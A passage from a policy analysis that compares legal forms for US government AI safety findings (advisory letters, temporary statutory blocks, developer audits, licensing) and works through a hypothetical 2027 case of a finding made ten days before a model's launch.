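The FDA's distinction between comments and holds would transfer easily. It depends on officials saying which one they are issuing, and they can do that by telephone as well as by letter. In June, OpenAI had to judge for itself how optional the White House's request was. A duty to write down reasons also works however quickly officials act, because they should already know why they are stopping a launch.

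These deadlines are much too long for AI releases. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days, less than the CPSC's ordinary notice period. Commerce lifted the Fable 5 order after 18 days, before the FDA's rules would have required written reasons. Several competing models could launch within the Transportation Secretary's 90 days. Shorter limits seem practical, because testers can rerun a software test within hours, whereas Vanda's animal study needed nine months. But some safety questions take longer to answer, such as whether determined attackers will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and a short deadline would force officials to decide before they know.

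A clinical hold also applies to one trial of one drug, while a developer can change a model's safeguards quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier while the June order was in force. A binding decision about an AI model would have to identify the version that officials tested, and they would need a way to check a repaired version quickly. The FDA's second deadline, for answering a company that has addressed its concerns, is therefore at least as relevant as the first.

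Section 6(b) would help a developer only when CAISI planned to publish. It would not have applied to the private conversations of June, or to a test result that CAISI passed privately to the White House. The NTSB's procedure fits this problem better because it requires the official who receives a finding to explain publicly what he will do about it. But the NTSB is independent of the department it advises, whereas CAISI and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who would in effect be replying to his own staff.

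The ban on using accident reports as evidence would suit AI testing poorly. Victims of a plane crash can hire experts to examine the wreckage and the maintenance records. But after a cyberattack using an AI model, government testers may be the only outsiders who examined the model with its safeguards off, and the developer may have since withdrawn it. A similar ban could leave victims without their best evidence. It might still be worth applying to what engineers tell testers in confidence, since frank cooperation is valuable and developers can refuse to take part.

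Classified evidence is less of a problem for older safety regulators. Peloton could watch the CPSC's video of a child being pulled under a treadmill, and a drug company has usually produced the data that worries the FDA. An AI developer is partly in the same position, because it has the model and can repeat a test if officials describe the method. Officials have a stronger case for keeping secret which foreign group is trying to get access, or the exact score that makes a model "covered". They could often tell the developer what the model did without revealing intelligence about who might exploit it. That would not work where the test itself is classified, as it is under Executive Order 14409, so the developer would have to rely on cleared staff or on a judge reviewing the evidence in private.

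## Proposals for the legal form of AI safety findings

A federal agency often needs a year or more to write a formal rule, while frontier developers launch new models every few weeks. An official worried about next week's launch therefore has an obvious reason to telephone the developer instead. In *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu (2011) argues that an agency's use of threats in place of law may be useful and not simply a "procedural end run". He finds threats easiest to justify when the facts are unclear and changing, such as soon after the invention of a technology or business model, and much harder to defend in a settled industry.

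Frontier AI meets Wu's condition about as well as any industry could. In June nobody knew how long the safeguards on a model like Fable 5 would hold, and a rule about jailbreaks written that month might have been out of date by autumn. Officials can also drop a request far faster than they can withdraw a published rule. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, and it gave up the idea in October.

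Jerry Brito (2014), replying to Wu, points out that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review within the executive branch and other checks on their power. Scholars had mostly argued about guidance documents that improperly create new law, and Brito thought they had overlooked policymaking through "completely unenforceable threats". That is close to what happened to OpenAI, since neither ONCD nor OSTP could have enforced the request to limit GPT-5.6. But the request came from the White House, so it bypassed Congress and the courts more than it bypassed the president's own staff.

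Lars Noah, another law professor, had made a related complaint in a 1997 article on "administrative arm-twisting", in which an agency threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit until a company agrees to something the agency could not have ordered. Because the company gives in, no court decides whether the agency had the power to require it.

Wu and his critics are partly answering different questions. Wu explains why a request may work better than a rule while the facts are unsettled, but not why the request should be unwritten or why the official should be able to use another department's powers as leverage. Some facts about AI can be settled quickly. For example, officials could have checked in a weekend whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Wu's argument also weakens as an industry settles down, but frontier AI may not do so for years, so an arrangement he would defend as temporary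 has no obvious end.

Proposals for reform differ in how much they would slow safety findings to provide written reasons, public records and judicial review.

### Advice that a developer may decline

The smallest change would keep voluntary testing and add a rule that no agency may penalise a developer for not following its advice. CAISI would send its finding in writing, label it as advice, and state which version of the model it had tested and with which safeguards. The developer could then decide whether to delay the launch.

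Executive Order 14409 already makes testing voluntary, but it doesn't forbid retaliation or give developers any enforceable rights. Congress would have to do both, perhaps by adapting the right to sue in the JAWBONE Act.

This approach should appeal to people who like the order but distrust how officials may use it. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, praised the order for not requiring every model to get a "federal permission slip". He also warned that a review with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later", and that officials might use it to pressure developers over lawful content. A ban on penalties would address part of that concern.

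Officials could also publish the terms of an advisory system without revealing any tests. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, asked for this, stating that the framework "must be public".

The main objection to advisory findings is that a developer could ignore one that turned out to be right. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for much stricter oversight, criticizes the current system, in which companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It argues that companies too often put profit ahead of safety and that outsiders usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. Advisory findings would leave these decisions with the companies, but they might change the legal consequences of ignoring a warning, because a developer that launched against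 written advice would have trouble telling a jury after an attack that nobody had warned it.

Penalties are also hard to define. Suppose a developer declines to wait, and Commerce sends it an export-control letter the next day. Commerce will say that it acted because the model was dangerous, and the finding will support that. Officials can quite easily evade a rule that forbids only punishment for refusing, but if the rule forbids any agency to act on the finding, the government can do nothing about a model that could shut down hospitals.

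Judge Lin's approach to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests a middle course. The government would have to prove that it would have issued the same order even if it had never asked for a delay.

### A temporary power to block a release

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the United States already licenses frontier models without a statute. It cites the export order against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and quotes a post in which Sam Altman said OpenAI was launching a preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Although OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, the post suggests that without the government's request, the general launch would have come on June 26 rather than July 9.

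The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate" and says Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

The Center for American Progress would apply these protections "regardless of the authority used". Without that phrase, Commerce could avoid the new procedure by sending another "is informed" letter under the export-control law, which Congress has exempted from review under the APA.

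Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to have this kind of power. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a system similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could "block or deter" the launch of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, or reverse the launch if it had already happened.

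Amodei's essay calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but does not describe that protection. It sets no time limit, and its outline of the power to block a release does not mention written reasons or courts. The Center therefore offers more detail on procedure, and Amodei offers more on the permitted grounds for a block. Neither says how many days a block should last.

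By September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relying on a Reuters report. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, an issue that has divided Congress at least as much as safety has.

A short statutory block has several advantages. A named official has to sign it, so the developer knows whether it has received an order. It expires on a fixed date unless the government takes further action, so officials can't block a release indefinitely by stalling. If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, Congress can write the safeguards from *Freedman* into the statute.

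But the new power could make private requests even harder to refuse. Control over approval was the strongest source of pressure that Parrillo found. An official with statutory power to block a release could phone a developer and threaten to use it unless the developer waited two weeks. Most developers would wait, and the official would not have to give a written reason or defend the delay in court. Congress could reduce this risk by making a formal notice the only lawful way for an official to seek a delay. CAISI could still explain its results and discuss fixes, much as the FDA comments on drug trials without imposing a clinical hold.

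Officials might also renew the block every time the developer changed the model, extending it from two weeks to three months. Even a two-week block could give a politically favored competitor a valuable head start. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead.

### Auditing the developer

Dean Ball, co-author of *Kicking the Tires*, would have the government stop judging individual models. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises an essay he wrote in June, when he was about to join OpenAI. (He said the views were his own.) Under his plan:

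- federal law would replace the state laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks
- private auditors would check whether each developer followed its own framework, and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI
- the government would certify the auditors, as it licenses accountants, but would not carry out reviews itself

Ball thinks that models change too fast for rules about particular models to keep up. He also worries that a delay of a few weeks can do serious financial harm, because developers earn back the cost of training a model in its first few months on the market. He predicted that the government's approach in June would "break the AI industry within three to six months". That period is nearly over, and developers are still launching models and raising money, although the administration also lifted both of the restrictions he was complaining about within weeks.

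Under his plan, no one in government would decide whether a particular model was ready, so there would be no reason for most last-minute phone calls. The plan is also the hardest of these schemes to staff. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, generously guesses that the country has about 500 top AI researchers, and asks which of them would audit a frontier developer when they could earn far more working for one.

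A more basic weakness is that auditors would measure a developer against its own promises, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if the results were alarming and the company launched anyway. Auditors who depend on a handful of developers for income may also hesitate to fail one.

#### The White House Accord

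The companies have already accepted a looser version of this idea. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Developers should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

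The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the result a "self-regulatory framework". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

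In December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them must do:

- by December 31, form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its own December deadline by signing a contract, then launch several models before anyone reported on its controls. The government also does not certify the auditors, though certification was central to Ball's plan.

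It is unclear how voluntary the dates were. Stan reports that the companies agreed to them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. One vice chair, Emil Michael, wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Another, Andrew Ferguson, led the Federal Trade Commission when it investigated Media Matters. Michael Kratsios, who also attended, runs OSTP, one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Nobody has reported a threat, and the companies may well have wanted common deadlines. But an executive who disliked a date would have had to say so to people who could hurt the company in several ways.

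#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could make audits compulsory. The bill closest to Ball's plan began as the Great American AI Act, a draft released on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

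On July 23 Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft. Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors. According to the sponsors' summary, cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a developer's duties would depend on its size and include publishing model cards (documents describing a model and its tests), managing risks under a written framework, undergoing independent audits and reporting serious incidents.

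None of the duties in that account requires a developer to wait for permission. The bill would give the public more information than the accord does, and it would make audits a legal requirement instead of a promise. But requiring audits does not reduce officials' power. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, Commerce could send another letter like the June 12 one to a developer that had passed every audit.

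### Licensing

Under a temporary block, a developer can launch unless the government objects in time. Under full licensing, the developer has to wait for the government to agree, so leaving an application unanswered also prevents the launch. The developer would submit its test results and a description of its safeguards, and government specialists would run their own tests. The licence might limit who could use the model.

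In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) called for an independent licensing body for advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a system close to licensing. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own mandatory safeguards. Independent examiners would work on site at AI developers, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

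Licensing has advantages. Testers would no longer have to ask for access, and a careful developer would not lose business to a careless one that skipped the tests. With published hazard levels, developers would also have known in June what they had to do to get a model cleared, which nobody could say at the time.

#### Amodei's November plan

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to control more than releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside developers, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a power to pace the frontier as a whole. The first two resemble the FRONTIER Act. The embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so they could see problems months before a launch. Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps". That seems generous,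 because the accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work.

The last two parts would let officials block a risky training run and would require a developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this waiting period.

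If the plan's waiting period applied to every developer for the same number of days, no official could shorten it for a friend or lengthen it for a critic, so officials would have very little to threaten anyone with. But someone would have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last one, and a developer facing a 90-day wait would have a strong reason to dispute that decision. The power to block a training run is more dangerous if misused, because officials would exercise it before there was a product or a customer, and outsiders would be even less likely to learn about a private request than they were in June.

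Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about rules of this kind, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the building and release of frontier models in ways that independent auditors can verify.

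#### Who could afford a licence

Sacks has a point about incentives, since Anthropic could pay for lawyers and test engineers that a new competitor could not. Stout makes the same argument in more detail. He says that if each new model adds only a little to the risk of cyberattacks, case-by-case review mostly creates a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". He compares it with the encryption export controls of the 1990s and the Clipper Chip, a government proposal that would have let officials unscramble private calls. He thinks a rule that officials present as a security measure can protect established companies long before anyone admits it.

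This objection is strongest against licensing and weaker against a law like the FRONTIER Act, which puts more duties on bigger developers. But as SmarterX notes, better algorithms now let developers reach the same abilities with far less computing power. Every proposal here must therefore choose between a threshold based on size or computing power, which could miss a small company with a dangerous model, and one based on ability, which would put that company through the same process as Google.

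Ball has a different worry about favouritism, that if only approved customers can use the best models, most will be organisations that already have money and power. The Center for American Progress gives an example in which officials secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. A licensing statute could forbid this, but someone would still have to find out that it had happened.

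### The four forms compared

The table assumes that Congress drafts each form carefully. A licence without deadlines or a block without written reasons would do worse.

| Form | Speed | Reasons | Secrecy | Court review | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Immediate; no compulsory delay | Written finding for the developer | Tests can stay secret while the terms are public | Only if officials threaten or penalise a refusal | Officials present a penalty as a separate decision |
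| Temporary block | Days, with a fixed end date | Written order that answers the developer's reply | Classified evidence goes to a judge and cleared staff | Within days | Repeated renewals, or private threats to use the power |
| Auditing the developer | Months; no effect on a launch date | Audit report measured against the developer's own plan | Depends on how much of the report the law makes public | Over penalties or an auditor's certificate | Weak plans and friendly auditors |
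| Licensing | Weeks or months before each launch | Written decision on each application | High, because applications contain trade secrets | After a refusal; slow decisions are harder to challenge | Stalling, and favours to established companies |

Auditing can also be combined with any of the other proposals. An auditor who visits twice a year could tell officials whether a developer's safeguards usually work, which would help them judge a worrying test result quickly.

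### A finding ten days before launch

Suppose that on Monday, March 8, 2027, CAISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer plans to launch on Thursday, March 18.

#### If the finding is advice

On March 9 CAISI sends the developer a written finding. In it, CAISI identifies the version tested, notes that the safeguards were off, describes the attack and recommends waiting three weeks so that companies can patch the flaws the model exploited. The first line states that the document is advice and that no agency may penalise the developer for declining it. CAISI records in a public log that it has sent a security recommendation, without naming the flaws.

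The developer replies on March 12. It has repeated the attack with the safeguards on, and they blocked nearly every attempt. It offers to delay the model's cybersecurity features for three weeks and launch the rest on time. If CAISI thinks this is a mistake, it can say so in a second letter, but the model still goes on sale on March 18 without a judge being involved.

A judge gets involved only if someone breaks the rule. Suppose a Commerce official emails the developer on March 16, threatening an export-control letter on Friday if it launches on Thursday. If the statute covers attempted coercion, as the JAWBONE Act would, the developer can sue on March 17, using the email as its main evidence. The judge can order Commerce not to carry out the threat while the case continues.

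The developer's position is worse if nobody sends an email and the export-control letter just arrives on March 19. It must then persuade a judge that Commerce was punishing it for refusing. The government will produce CAISI's finding and say it was protecting the public. If the law puts the burden of proof on the government, Commerce has to explain why it waited until the developer had refused, and why it left similar models alone. If the burden is on the developer, it will need officials' internal messages, and it may not get them until the model is out of date.

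#### If officials can block the launch

Now suppose Congress has created a 14-day block. The deadlines here are only an illustration:

- **March 8:** CAISI sends its results to the developer and to the official who holds the power, ideally someone who does not run export controls.
- **March 10:** The official sends a formal notice. It names the version, summarises the unclassified evidence and states what repair would satisfy the government. The developer's cleared staff can read a classified annex.
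- **March 12:** The developer answers in writing. It sends its own tests of the safeguards and argues that two models already on sale can carry out the same attack.
- **March 15:** The official signs an order blocking the general launch until April 1. The order has to respond to both of the developer's arguments and explain why blocking only the cybersecurity features would not be enough. The government files the order in court the same day and publishes a notice that the order exists.
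- **March 22:** The judge must rule by this date.

The case therefore reaches a judge on March 15, three days before the planned launch, and, following *Freedman*, the developer does not have to start it. A less demanding version would leave it to the developer to sue, which Anthropic chose not to do in June.

The judge would ask whether the official considered the model as the developer meant to sell it, with its safeguards on, whether the official responded to the evidence about the two rival models, and whether a smaller restriction would have worked. The judge would not try to decide how dangerous AI is, and would probably defer to the government on a close technical question, so most blocks would survive. Having to answer these questions in writing by March 15 might stop more weak orders than the judge would.

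If the judge rejects the order on March 22, the developer can launch that day, four days late. If the judge upholds it, the block ends on April 1 unless the government extends it, which it can do once, with the judge's permission and on new evidence. If the developer sends CAISI a stronger classifier on March 19, the statute could give the testers three days to try it and require the official to lift the block early if the classifier meets the conditions in the March 10 notice.

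Ten days leaves enough time for this exchange, but testers will sometimes find a problem much later. If CAISI had made its discovery on March 16, the official would need the power to block the launch the next day with a single page of reasons. The developer could reply on March 19, and the official would have to confirm or withdraw the order by March 22. The government would still have to file the order in court on the day the official signed it.
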